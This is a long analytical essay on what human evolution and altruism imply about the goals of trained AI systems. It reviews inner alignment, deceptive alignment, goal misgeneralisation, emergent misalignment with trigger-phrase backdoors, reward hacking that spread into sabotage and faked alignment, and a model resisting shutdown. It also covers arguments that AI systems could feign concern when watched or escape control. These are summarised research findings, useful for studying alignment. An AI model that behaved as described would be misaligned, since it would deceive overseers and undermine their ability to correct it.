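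The economist Ernst Fehr and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected to this explanation in 2003, arguing that our ancestors also met people they were unlikely to see again, and that treating such people like familiar partners could be dangerous. Selection should therefore have favoured an ability to tell the two apart. People seem to have this ability, because in experiments they cooperate more when a game is repeated or when others will learn what they did. If they understand the difference, confusion alone is unlikely to explain their generosity in one-off games.

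Fehr and Henrich instead defended strong reciprocity, which *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* defines as a willingness to make sacrifices to cooperate without present or future rewards. Supporters usually attribute it to cultural group selection or to genes and culture evolving together.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, accept that people can tell one-off encounters from repeated ones, but not with certainty, since any living person might turn up again. Someone who helps a stranger they never meet again loses only the effort or resources spent on one act, while someone who refuses to help a future partner may lose years of cooperation. The first loss is usually much smaller, so selection should favour erring towards helping.

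The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how large the difference can be. The table uses the same cost and benefit as before, with a partner that plays tit-for-tat and interactions that last 10 rounds on average.

| Player's choice | Offspring gained if they never meet again | Offspring gained if they keep meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Play tit-for-tat | 2 | 20 |
| Always refuse | 3 | 3 |

Compared with refusing, helping a stranger loses 1 offspring if the two never meet again and gains 17 if they do. Helping is therefore better on average when the chance of meeting again exceeds about 6%. A player who is 90% sure of never seeing the stranger again would still average 3.8 offspring by helping and 3 by refusing. If only half of all strangers play tit-for-tat and the rest always refuse, the chance of meeting again must exceed about 11% for helping to be better.

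Delton and colleagues simulated the evolution of helping in populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The computer paired agents at random and gave each an imperfect clue to whether its interaction would be repeated. The researchers varied how common one-off interactions were, how long repeated ones lasted, how much helping was worth and how reliable the clues were. Agents evolved to help even when the clues suggested that the interaction was a one-off.

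The model is a partial answer to Fehr and Henrich. Agents can be good at recognising one-off encounters and cooperate less in them, but still cooperate in some. An experimenter's promise that players will never meet is also only one clue, and a player may have others, such as signs that the stranger belongs to the same community.

But the result depends on what happens after a refusal. An agent that refused at first had to keep refusing, so a wrong guess could greatly reduce its number of offspring. A real person could refuse a stranger, then start helping if they met again. Against a tit-for-tat partner in the example above, this person would gain about 18.3 offspring in a repeated interaction, only 1.7 fewer than by helping from the start. Helping a stranger would then be the better bet only if the chance of meeting again exceeded 37%. If partners never forgave a refusal, the threshold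 would return to about 6%, so the model explains generosity best in a society where people rarely forgive a first refusal.

In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, Matthew Zefferman rejects the explanation and argues that the model instead shows the benefits of a psychology for learning norms. The dictator game also fits the model poorly, because the stranger has no chance to help in return. Uncertainty about future meetings could well contribute to generosity but is unlikely to explain all of it.

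These explanations differ on whether one-off generosity departs from what selection favoured. If generous feelings evolved where one-off encounters were very rare, then gifts in anonymous games depart from it. According to Delton and colleagues, selection favoured helping even people one would probably never meet again, because the gains from that policy overall outweighed the losses. On their account, a gift falls outside the conditions in which generosity evolved only if the giver and recipient are guaranteed never to meet again, a guarantee our ancestors never had.

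Delton and colleagues ran two versions of their simulation. In one, agents formed the most accurate beliefs they could, and selection changed how often they helped despite believing that an encounter was a one-off. In the other, agents never helped in an encounter they believed to be a one-off, but selection changed how much evidence they needed before believing it. Helping evolved in both versions. A person built like the first kind of agent could fully accept that a stranger will never repay them and still want to help.

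## What human evolution shows about the goals of trained AI systems

Natural selection favoured traits only because they spread genes, yet the people it produced adopt strangers' children and use contraception. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, see this as a warning about trained AI systems. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score on a measure called the training objective. The trained system may still pursue something else, called its learned goal. A system has a goal in this sense if its behaviour tends towards the same outcome in many different situations, whether or not it has feelings.

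The argument from evolution runs as follows:

1. Selection favoured traits only for their effects on the transmission of genes.
2. The minds it built pursue other things, such as food, sex and the welfare of children.
3. When people gain new means of getting these things, they use them even if they pass on fewer genes as a result.
4. AI training resembles selection in the relevant respect, because it preserves whatever improves the measured result, regardless of the goal behind the improvement.
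5. A trained system's learned goal may therefore differ from its training objective, and the difference may appear only when the system has options that it lacked in training.

If the premises hold, the cautious conclusion follows fairly easily, because one clear case is enough to show that something can happen. Most of the dispute is about how likely such a difference is and how much harm it would do, and one case provides little evidence about either.

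### How the argument developed

The argument began as a point about people. In 2007 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied Tooby and Cosmides's view of organisms to the taste for sugar and fat, in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay that does not discuss AI. The taste led our ancestors to scarce calories and now leads people to ice cream. He wrote that someone who deliberately aimed to spread their alleles would eat a cookie only if they were starving. He compared organisms to screwdrivers, which do not change shape when someone tries them on the wrong screw, because their purpose exists in the designer's mind and not in the tool. *Thou Art Godshatter*, which he wrote the same month, adds that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

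Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this point into a theory of machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for parameters that score well, and they asked what happens when it produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser and gave the human brain as an example from nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* illustrates the idea with hunger. Selection gave the writer hunger, and he worked out for himself how to satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

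Hubinger and colleagues called the problem of matching the system's own objective to the training objective "inner alignment". Good scores in training do not prove that the two match, because a different objective may produce the same behaviour there. They also described deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its developers want so that training will not change its goal. Human evolution has no precedent for this, because our ancestors did not know about selection and so could not plan around it.

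In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were conflating three claims. The weak claim is that humans do not maximise their genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The two stronger claims are that the future would not be very good if an AI system valued goodness only as people value genetic fitness, and that AI systems will not be generous to humanity by default.

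Soares thought the weak claim should be uncontroversial. Few people would agree to die so that a being made from their atoms could spread their genes as effectively as possible. For the claim about goodness, he argued that similar goals can lead to very different results when pursued to the extreme. Parents would probably still love a child who exchanged its genome for a silicon body, even though none of their genes would survive. But this argument also assumes that an AI system will be powerful enough to pursue its goal to such extremes.

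Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in *You Don't Get What You Train For*, a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter responds to the intuition that developers who keep selecting friendly responses will end up with friendly systems. One of the book's examples is sucralose, which gives people the sweetness of sugar without the calories that made a taste for sweetness useful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the link between a system's training and its eventual goals to be too complicated for engineers to predict.

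### Whether selection had a fixed target

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects to the idea that selection optimised humans for fitness. He imagines breeding for a light colour in a population of 100 moths, where the light allele starts at 60%. The breeder uses all 36 moths with two light alleles, 36 of the 48 with one, and 8 of the 16 with none. If each parent contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each light allele in the original population leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one leaves 32.5, so the light allele rises to 67.5%. The breeder is selecting for lightness, and these two averages, which are the alleles' fitnesses, only measure how strong that selection is.

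The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the pollution fell. Some bacteria produce a toxin and its antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, selection favours bacteria that stop making the toxin, and later those that also stop making the antidote. Making the toxin then becomes an advantage again. AI developers can instead reward the same thing throughout training, such as labelling pictures correctly. Sotala concludes that AI systems should be much more likely than people to do what their training selected for.

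Critics replied that a constant objective can also favour different behaviour at different times. For example, AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go, might do well early in training with a tactic that later opponents can defeat, although its objective is always to win. Sotala answered that a winning position looks much the same throughout training, whereas selection on the bacteria favours opposite traits at different times. He accepted that behaviour may shift by some unknown amount in new conditions, and objected only to the stronger claim that human evolution should lead us to expect a catastrophic shift.

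Sotala is right that selection has no target, as Symons also argued, but the argument depends only on traits spreading because of their effects on gene transmission, which is as true of dark moths as of light ones. His contrast with AI is also weaker in practice, because the criterion usually changes during training. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly, then to complete tasks such as coding. Wade's beetle experiment showed that even a constant criterion does not determine how a system will meet it.

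### Whether people have departed from what selection favoured

Sotala also doubts that contraception broke the link between human desires and reproduction. People limited their families long before modern contraception, if only by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, and wealth may have returned us to foragers' preferences. Sotala thinks people still mostly pursue what selection led them to pursue, including having children.

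One critic pointed out that sperm banks are a harder case for Sotala. Some donors have hundreds of genetic children while giving up very little, yet hardly any men try to do the same. Sotala replied that sperm banks did not exist when human desires evolved, so selection never favoured using them. This explains the behaviour, but it also supports the argument that people keep their old desires when new options appear.

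Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans have succeeded at spreading their genes. Taking the population of a typical great ape species as a mild success, he estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better. He adds that if intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out, and we have found none.

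Commenters on his essay replied that selection favours alleles that increase their share of the population, not the size of the population. The helping allele in the earlier example raised the population's average number of offspring, but it still became rarer when partners were random. An allele that benefits its carriers but shrinks the population can spread even if it drives the species extinct. The size of the human population is therefore poor evidence that human minds pursue what selection favours.

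Cannell's argument is stronger as a claim about outcomes. People have made a great many copies of their genes by wanting children rather than the copies themselves, so an AI whose learned goal differs from the objective it was trained on need not be disastrous. He expects AI to turn out similarly if power is divided among many systems whose differences average out. But he accepts that if one system suddenly took over the world, a better comparison would be a single medieval person doing so by magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the world under that person would still do reasonably well, judged by how well genes are copied.

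### Whether training resembles selection

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, a computer calculates how the system's error would change if each parameter were slightly larger, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. For a parameter *θ* and an error *L*, the change is

Δ*θ* = −*η* × (slope of *L* with respect to *θ*),

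where *η* sets the size of the step.

Selection works in a similar way. With fair inheritance, the Price equation gives the change in a population's average trait as Cov(*w*, *g*)/*w̄*. If fitness rises with the trait in a straight line of slope *s*, the covariance is *s*Var(*g*), so

Δ*ḡ* = *s* × Var(*g*)/*w̄*.

The average trait therefore moves in the direction that increases fitness, and variation in the population helps set the size of the step. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* makes the same comparison and adds that calculating the slope directly is vastly more efficient than natural selection.

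Neither equation has a term for motive. If two sets of parameters produce the same error on every training example, the error does not make gradient descent favour the set whose goal matches the objective. Selection is similar in this respect, as the argument requires. It could not distinguish a tender mother from a calculating one if both gave the same care with the same loss to their own reproduction.

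Natural selection and gradient descent also differ greatly, and *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the amount of information as the most important difference. Everything selection built had to fit into a genome of 3 billion DNA letters, about 750 megabytes, and selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates an adjustment to billions of parameters after every batch of training data. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a further reason to doubt that AI systems will end up with human values, and recommend using biological analogies "with care".

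The same difference can also support a more hopeful view. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not tie a desire to it. A language model learns the concepts of honesty and human welfare from its training text, so later training can connect them to its behaviour. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, makes this case, though it accepts that a model can represent what its developers want without acting on it.

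### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the argument compares AI training with the wrong process. He mainly discusses the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow and the methods that kept it safe stop working, but he also discusses goals. Selection shaped the genes that build a brain, and each brain then learned for itself. He calculates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one.

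Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two systems that learned from different data, rather than one system trained in one setting and used in another. Pope concludes that learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to AI than evolution is, and that the gap between human values and genetic fitness provides no evidence about AI goals.

The American writer Zvi Mowshowitz did not find this reassuring. He argued that if people's goals depend so heavily on what they happen to learn, the goals of future AI systems may depend just as heavily on details of their training, which developers keep changing. He added that if people did consciously try to maximise their genetic fitness, we would surely count it as good news about AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least some bad news.

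Mowshowitz's logic is sound, but human evolution may be only slightly bad news. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. We would expect people to have proxy motives even if AI training reliably instilled its objective, because no human ancestor could perceive fitness or had a concept of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding proxy motives in humans was 99% if AI training usually fails to instil its objective and 90% if it usually succeeds. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then raise the probability that training usually fails from 50% to only about 52%.

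Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputed Pope's claim that before human culture, each generation's learning was lost when that generation died. Kulveit pointed out that animals also pass on information through imitation, hormones and changes to their surroundings, such as beavers' dams. He thought nobody understands the rise of human culture well enough to rule out something similar in AI. This objection matters more for whether AI's abilities could jump suddenly than for what goals it would have. Kulveit shared Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from evolution, and he noted that selection has kept brains mostly aligned with it in every species except ours.

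### Selective breeding

Selective breeding resembles AI development more closely than natural selection does, because breeders and developers both choose the selection criterion and the conditions. The essay on selective breeding gives the example of dogs, which have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and, in many breeds, hardly ever attack people unprompted. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, suggested that if careful people bred humans for friendliness, the process might not break down until the humans' abilities were far beyond our own.

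The comparison is encouraging but has limits. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who suited them better. Breeders can select only for traits they observe, and developers often can't measure what they want. A coding system rewarded for passing tests can earn the reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

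Researchers can now also get evidence about the goals of trained systems by training one, changing its surroundings and observing what it pursues. In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. In another of their experiments, an agent trained on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese.

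The 2022 version of their paper calls this failure goal misgeneralisation. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going to it.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reported a similar case in 2022. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner anyway and collected penalties.

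Some critics of the evolution argument say the maze result shows consistency, since the agent did exactly what it had done in training. They are right, and a developer who knew which actions training had reinforced could have predicted the result. But a developer who assumed the agent had learned to seek cheese would have been wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake from its perfect training scores.

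### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiments on games involved small agents and ambiguities that were easy to describe. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a less expected result in language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

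They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The table shows how often its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people.

| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Code with hidden flaws | 20% |
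| Secure code | 0% |
| Flawed code that the user requested for a security class | about 0% |
| Flawed code only when a trigger phrase is present, tested with the phrase | about 50% |
| The same, tested without the phrase | under 0.1% |

The comparison with the security class is the most informative because the assistant wrote the same kind of flawed code in both sets of examples but deceived the user in only one. The model therefore seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write bad code. The trigger result matters for safety testing because a tester who did not know the trigger phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

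The 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use. Rates also varied between models. The version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They found patterns of internal activity that became stronger after such fine-tuning, including one they linked to morally questionable characters in the model's original training text. Strengthening this pattern made answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Further training on only a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

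### Reward hacking that spreads

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples deliberately. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied how a similar change could arise by accident. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure. For example, a program can end early with a signal that makes the tests appear to have passed.

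The researchers started with a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones. They chose tasks from Anthropic's coding exercises that they knew a system could cheat on.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave worse on tests that had nothing to do with the rewarded tricks. When they asked it to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, in about half of cases it reasoned privately about pretending to share its developers' aims. The training had never rewarded either behaviour.

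MacDiarmid and colleagues tested several remedies:

- **Ordinary safety training.** They rewarded the model for good behaviour in conversations. It then behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks that it carried out by itself.
- **More varied safety training.** Including situations closer to those tasks was more effective.
- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that did not learn to hack its rewards did not develop the wider misconduct.
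- **Inoculation prompting.** They told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in these exercises. It still cheated on more than 99% of them, but wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

In both the inoculation prompting and security class experiments, the unwanted behaviour spread much less when the instructions made it legitimate. Inoculation prompting is only a partial remedy, because the model still cheats and developers have to know which kind of cheating to permit.

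The study also made hacking more likely than usual by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable exercises. It shows that ordinary training methods can produce this pattern under favourable conditions, but not how often they do.

Mia Taylor and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), found that training models on harmless cheating can lead to more serious misbehavior. They fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of tricks such as filling a poem with the words a grader was counting. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then wrote about ruling as a dictator in some answers and tried to avoid being shut down.

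### How much the analogy still adds

These experiments are much better evidence than human evolution that learned behaviour can differ from what developers intended. They use the same training methods as developers, and researchers can change one condition at a time, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with a different reward.

The experiments also produced results that no one would have expected from the analogy with evolution. A taste for sugar persists in new conditions, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. But the language models changed in areas far from their training, and rewording a request could prevent it. As the essay on selective breeding observes, people's values do not usually swing so widely because of a few recent rewards. Nothing in the history of human desires would lead us to expect that telling a model it may cheat would make it less likely to sabotage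 its developers' work.

The experiments are weaker evidence about goals than about behaviour. An agent that runs past a coin in level after level has a fairly clear learned goal, but a model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time may have no stable goal, and may be imitating different characters from its training text at different times.

These experiments also have not tested the situation that most concerns Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a system is far more capable than its developers and has options that nobody foresaw. Human beings are the nearest thing to an example of it. But no one set the criterion for human evolution, checked our ancestors' motives or corrected them along the way, and AI developers can try to do all three. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill accepts that evolution illustrates how training does not automatically make a system pursue the intended goal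 in new conditions, but he considers it a bad guide to how hard the problem is. That seems right. The analogy gives developers a reason to test systems outside the conditions of their training, but they cannot use it to predict how often systems will fail those tests.

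## Whether the routes to altruism exist for AI systems

Natural selection favoured only behaviour that spread alleles, not concern for others as such, yet people came to care about one another. On a hopeful reading, if a process that rewarded only results produced concern for others once, AI training may do so too, especially if developers deliberately reward kindness. On another reading, this concern came from particular conditions that AI systems may lack as they develop, such as living among relatives and among neighbours who remembered how others had treated them.

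To apply the theory of altruism to AI, we need an equivalent of fitness. The nearest is probably the number of copies of a system that people or other AI systems make and run, including copies of later systems that inherit its traits.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will shape AI systems whatever their developers intend. Selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer copies because of those traits. He expects AI systems to meet these conditions because companies will run many versions, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

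Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less careful company tells its agent not to get caught. The less restricted agent has every option the other has and a few more, so it will tend to earn more, and rival companies will copy it. Deceptive systems could spread this way even if nobody wanted them. Hendrycks then argues that the mechanisms that made people and other animals cooperative would lead AI systems to help one another more than they help us.

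### Shared code in place of shared genes

Copies of one AI model have the same parameters, so in a population that also contained other models, their relatedness would be 1. Selection could favour a copy that gave up fitness to help other copies if they gained more than it lost, as it favoured sharing among the cloned robots in the simulation. People carry none of an AI system's parameters. Hendrycks observes that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. He states Hamilton's inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his point, because kin selection would not favour AI systems that gave up fitness to help people.

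Copies of a language model share parameters, but that alone does not give them a motive to help each other. Hamilton's rule describes which inherited tendencies spread, so a tendency to help copies would first have to arise and then increase the number of copies. A running copy usually has no offspring, and the developer decides how many copies to run, based mostly on how well the model performs overall.

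Copies could also cooperate without caring about one another. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), discussing his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, notes that they could do so if their goals were about the world and not about themselves. Two copies that both want a bridge built can work together, but two copies that each want to own the bridge are rivals. Byrnes has no opinion on which sort of goal they would have. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.)

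AI systems could care about people without being related to them. In humans, kin selection produced feelings that respond to cues such as a shared childhood, even between people who are not related. If AI systems came to care about one another, their concern might extend to people, provided it responded to something people also do, such as describing their distress in words. Nobody knows what cues that concern would respond to.

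### Repeated dealings

Reciprocity does not require kinship, and it can work between species, as it does with cleaner fish and their clients. But each party must have something to lose if the other stops cooperating. We rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because they have little to offer us. Hendrycks argues that reciprocity between people and AI systems will last only as long as people can benefit the AI systems.

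The repeated prisoner's dilemma makes his point more precise. For cooperation to last, the chance of another round must exceed *c*/*b*, where *c* is what an AI system loses by helping a person and *b* is what it gains from that person's help. If the system becomes so capable that the person's help is worth only 1.1 times what it gives up, the chance must exceed 91%, compared with one third in the earlier example. If the help is worth no more than what the system gives up, repeated meetings can't sustain cooperation. Two AI systems of similar ability could still gain a lot from each other, so they might go on cooperating and leave people out.

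People have more to offer than their labour, though. They own the computers, supply the electricity, and can retrain a system or switch it off. As long as people can actually do these things, even a very capable system has something to lose. This gives it a reason to behave well but no reason to care about anyone, and that first reason would disappear if the system could keep itself running.

### Reputation

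Copies of one model share a reputation, since a user who learns that one copy lied is likely to distrust the others. Developers can also record an AI system's behaviour far more completely than people record their neighbours'. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that overseers can see everything a system does, test it in invented situations and examine its internal workings, so faking concern should be harder for an AI system than for a person. Another commenter suggested that cooperative agents might recognise ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them, which would keep them from gaining much power.

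Byrnes replies that, unless others can read its mind, a clever but ruthless system would cooperate whenever it benefited from doing so. It would work out what people were looking for and do that whenever they might be watching. Some cleaner fish likewise behave well mainly to attract bystanders. Reputation can keep AI systems well behaved where observers see what they do, but it favours real concern over pretence only if pretence is difficult or takes a lot of resources to keep up.

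### Competition between groups

Group selection tends to make members kind to one another and hostile to outsiders. Hendrycks gives the example of chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops without mercy. He adds that a group of AI systems and people would lose to a group of AI systems alone, unless the people contributed something useful.

A group of copies of one model is an extreme case because its members do not vary. Selection within the group therefore cannot favour free riders, and only selection between groups remains. A developer who kept or discarded whole teams of agents based on their joint results would be doing roughly what Muir did with his cages of hens, and might get rid of agents that succeed by obstructing their teammates. People outside the team would benefit only if the developer counted effects on them in the team's score. Even then, as with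 Wade's beetles, the score might improve in a way that nobody wanted.

Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent systems might become moral through reasoning. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, AI systems act on those truths, and the results are good for people. He doubts that we should rely on all three being true. For example, a powerful system that concluded it should maximise pleasure might replace people with AI systems that produced more pleasure from the same energy. He has more hope for measures designed by people, such as better training rewards, artificial consciences, and institutions in which cooperative AI systems restrain the others.

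### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people often killed or did not breed from dogs that attacked humans. They think Hendrycks starts with a definition of selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

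On one account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems fit this definition, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. The breeders' aims determine which traits spread in a domesticated population. Those traits can still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and may build AI weapons.

Competition between companies could still produce ruthless systems that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, partly because customers or regulators demanded safety. For example, the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its designers do not understand its inner workings. But designers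 may not need that understanding to shape how AI behaves, since breeders domesticated animals without knowing anything about DNA.

The comparison with aviation works less well for deception, because successful lies, unlike plane crashes, go unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system that hides its selfishness from developers must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to build up selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and responding. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but selfish aims might arise in training without gradual selection, and Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside.

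They also leave aside instrumental convergence, the argument that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. Boudry has since addressed it briefly in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), saying it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

Both sides agree that if AI systems escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing power, selection would be blind and the result could be very dangerous. They dispute how likely this is. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry reports that three scientists criticised his and Friederich's position in a paper on "Evolvable AI", and that the same journal has published his commentary and their reply.

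When a domesticated AI system helps people, the help counts as mutual benefit rather than altruism in the biological sense, because people make more copies of systems that help them. Selection therefore does not work against such help. But developers can reward only the help they notice, and a system that seeks only their approval may provide as much of that help as one that cares about people.

### Whether human kindness would be hard to reproduce

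In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares (2022) rejects the hopeful view that an AI system might come to care about other agents if it learned among them and was rewarded for treating them well. The argument for this view is that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, and people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so real concern for others must have been an advantage. Soares gives four reasons to doubt that AI systems would develop such concern. Commenters on Byrnes's post have since raised objections that apply to several of these reasons.

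His first reason is that kindness was only one way for our ancestors to form alliances and win trust, and so leave more children. An AI system might win trust through a record of honesty, by making its thinking easy to inspect, or by merging with its allies. The commenter who expected overseers to see through fake concern objected that a person who pretended to care about their friends, and exploited them when possible, would do very badly in the long run, because people read one another well and keeping up two stories is hard work. Byrnes thinks keeping up two stories is easy, since we do it whenever we discuss the plot of a television drama and then its actors. He suspects that lying is tiring mainly because most of us aren't sociopaths. The human evidence favours the commenter, but it comes from deceivers and observers of similar intelligence.

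Human kindness also depends on details that could vary between minds, such as how far people adopt someone else's goals, how long their patience lasts and what kinds of cheating they mind. Soares expects these details to turn out differently in a mind very unlike ours, with results we might not recognise as kind. This objection is stronger against a system that learns social behaviour from scratch than against a language model, which has learned from a huge amount of human writing. Byrnes, who is not an optimist, accepts that imitating people makes today's language models non-ruthless by default.

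Empathy may depend on how the brain is built. Soares finds it plausible that people use the same machinery to model others as to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain is painful. An AI system with separate machinery for the two could predict a person's pain without being moved by it. The commenter who wrote about faking friendship saw no reason why an AI system's machinery would have to match a person's. Selection for seeming like a good ally worked on people, and similar selection might work on AI systems through a different mechanism. Neither side has shown which features of the brain are essential.

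Finally, an AI system that examines its own motives may not keep the kind ones. Suppose it notices that it is kind only to people it can see on camera. It could remove the inconsistency by being kind to distant people as well, or by giving up kindness altogether. A commenter replied that people interpret new experiences in the light of values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Soares himself gives an example in which reflection makes someone kinder. The person enjoys mocking opponents, feels a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops. The example supports his claim that small differences can have large effects, but it gives no reason to expect reflection to eliminate kindness.

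### Studying sympathy without repeating evolution

Even if selection on AI systems would not produce sympathy, researchers might copy the mechanism that produces it in people. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that AI researchers should study how people acquire their values during their lives, since each person is an intelligent system that came to care about something.

Byrnes has a similar aim, but starts from a particular theory of the brain. He thinks evolution built a brain that learns through reinforcement and has an unusual reward function (the rule that determines what counts as rewarding). In the right surroundings, this function leads people to care about their friends, take pride in themselves and try to fit in. If researchers could work out this function, they could write something like it into an AI system without rerunning human evolution.

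Byrnes does not expect sympathy to appear in AI systems unless programmers work to produce it. Programmers normally choose the reward function, and the system then learns from it, so training does not search for a kinder one as evolution did. A system could also be capable without sympathy, as some intelligent and competent human sociopaths are. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, but the human example doesn't prove it. Making a kind person may also require a human body and a childhood in a human community, which would be impractical to give an AI system.

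### Byrnes's case for expecting ruthless AI

Byrnes calls a system ruthless if it is indifferent to people's welfare except where that welfare affects the system's own goals. His prediction is about future superintelligence, not today's language models. An AI system that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, must have some way of finding actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two ways could matter here: imitating people, or searching for whatever actions bring about a desired result.

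Search is ruthless by default. A system whose goal is to make a human happy will search for the surest way to do it, which might be to drug them. Imitating people avoids this because most people are not ruthless, but Byrnes thinks imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of the thousands of years in which humans invented writing, science and industry. He claims that the models could do the same only if something in the box kept selecting ideas by their results, and that this selection would gradually replace whatever kindness they had learned from human text.

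Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, because love evolved even though a ruthless person who wanted only grandchildren could copy anything useful that a loving person did. Byrnes argues that evolution had no way to build a desire only for grandchildren into the brain, and that people don't plan well enough over the long term to profit from one. This fits the evidence that selection works through proxy motives. He also argues that neither limit would protect us from a superintelligent system, because developers choose its rewards directly and it could plan far better than we can.

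His critics question several steps:

- Imitation and search may not be the only possibilities, since people also learn from things that surprise them. Byrnes replied that surprises improve our beliefs about the world but do not tell us what to do.
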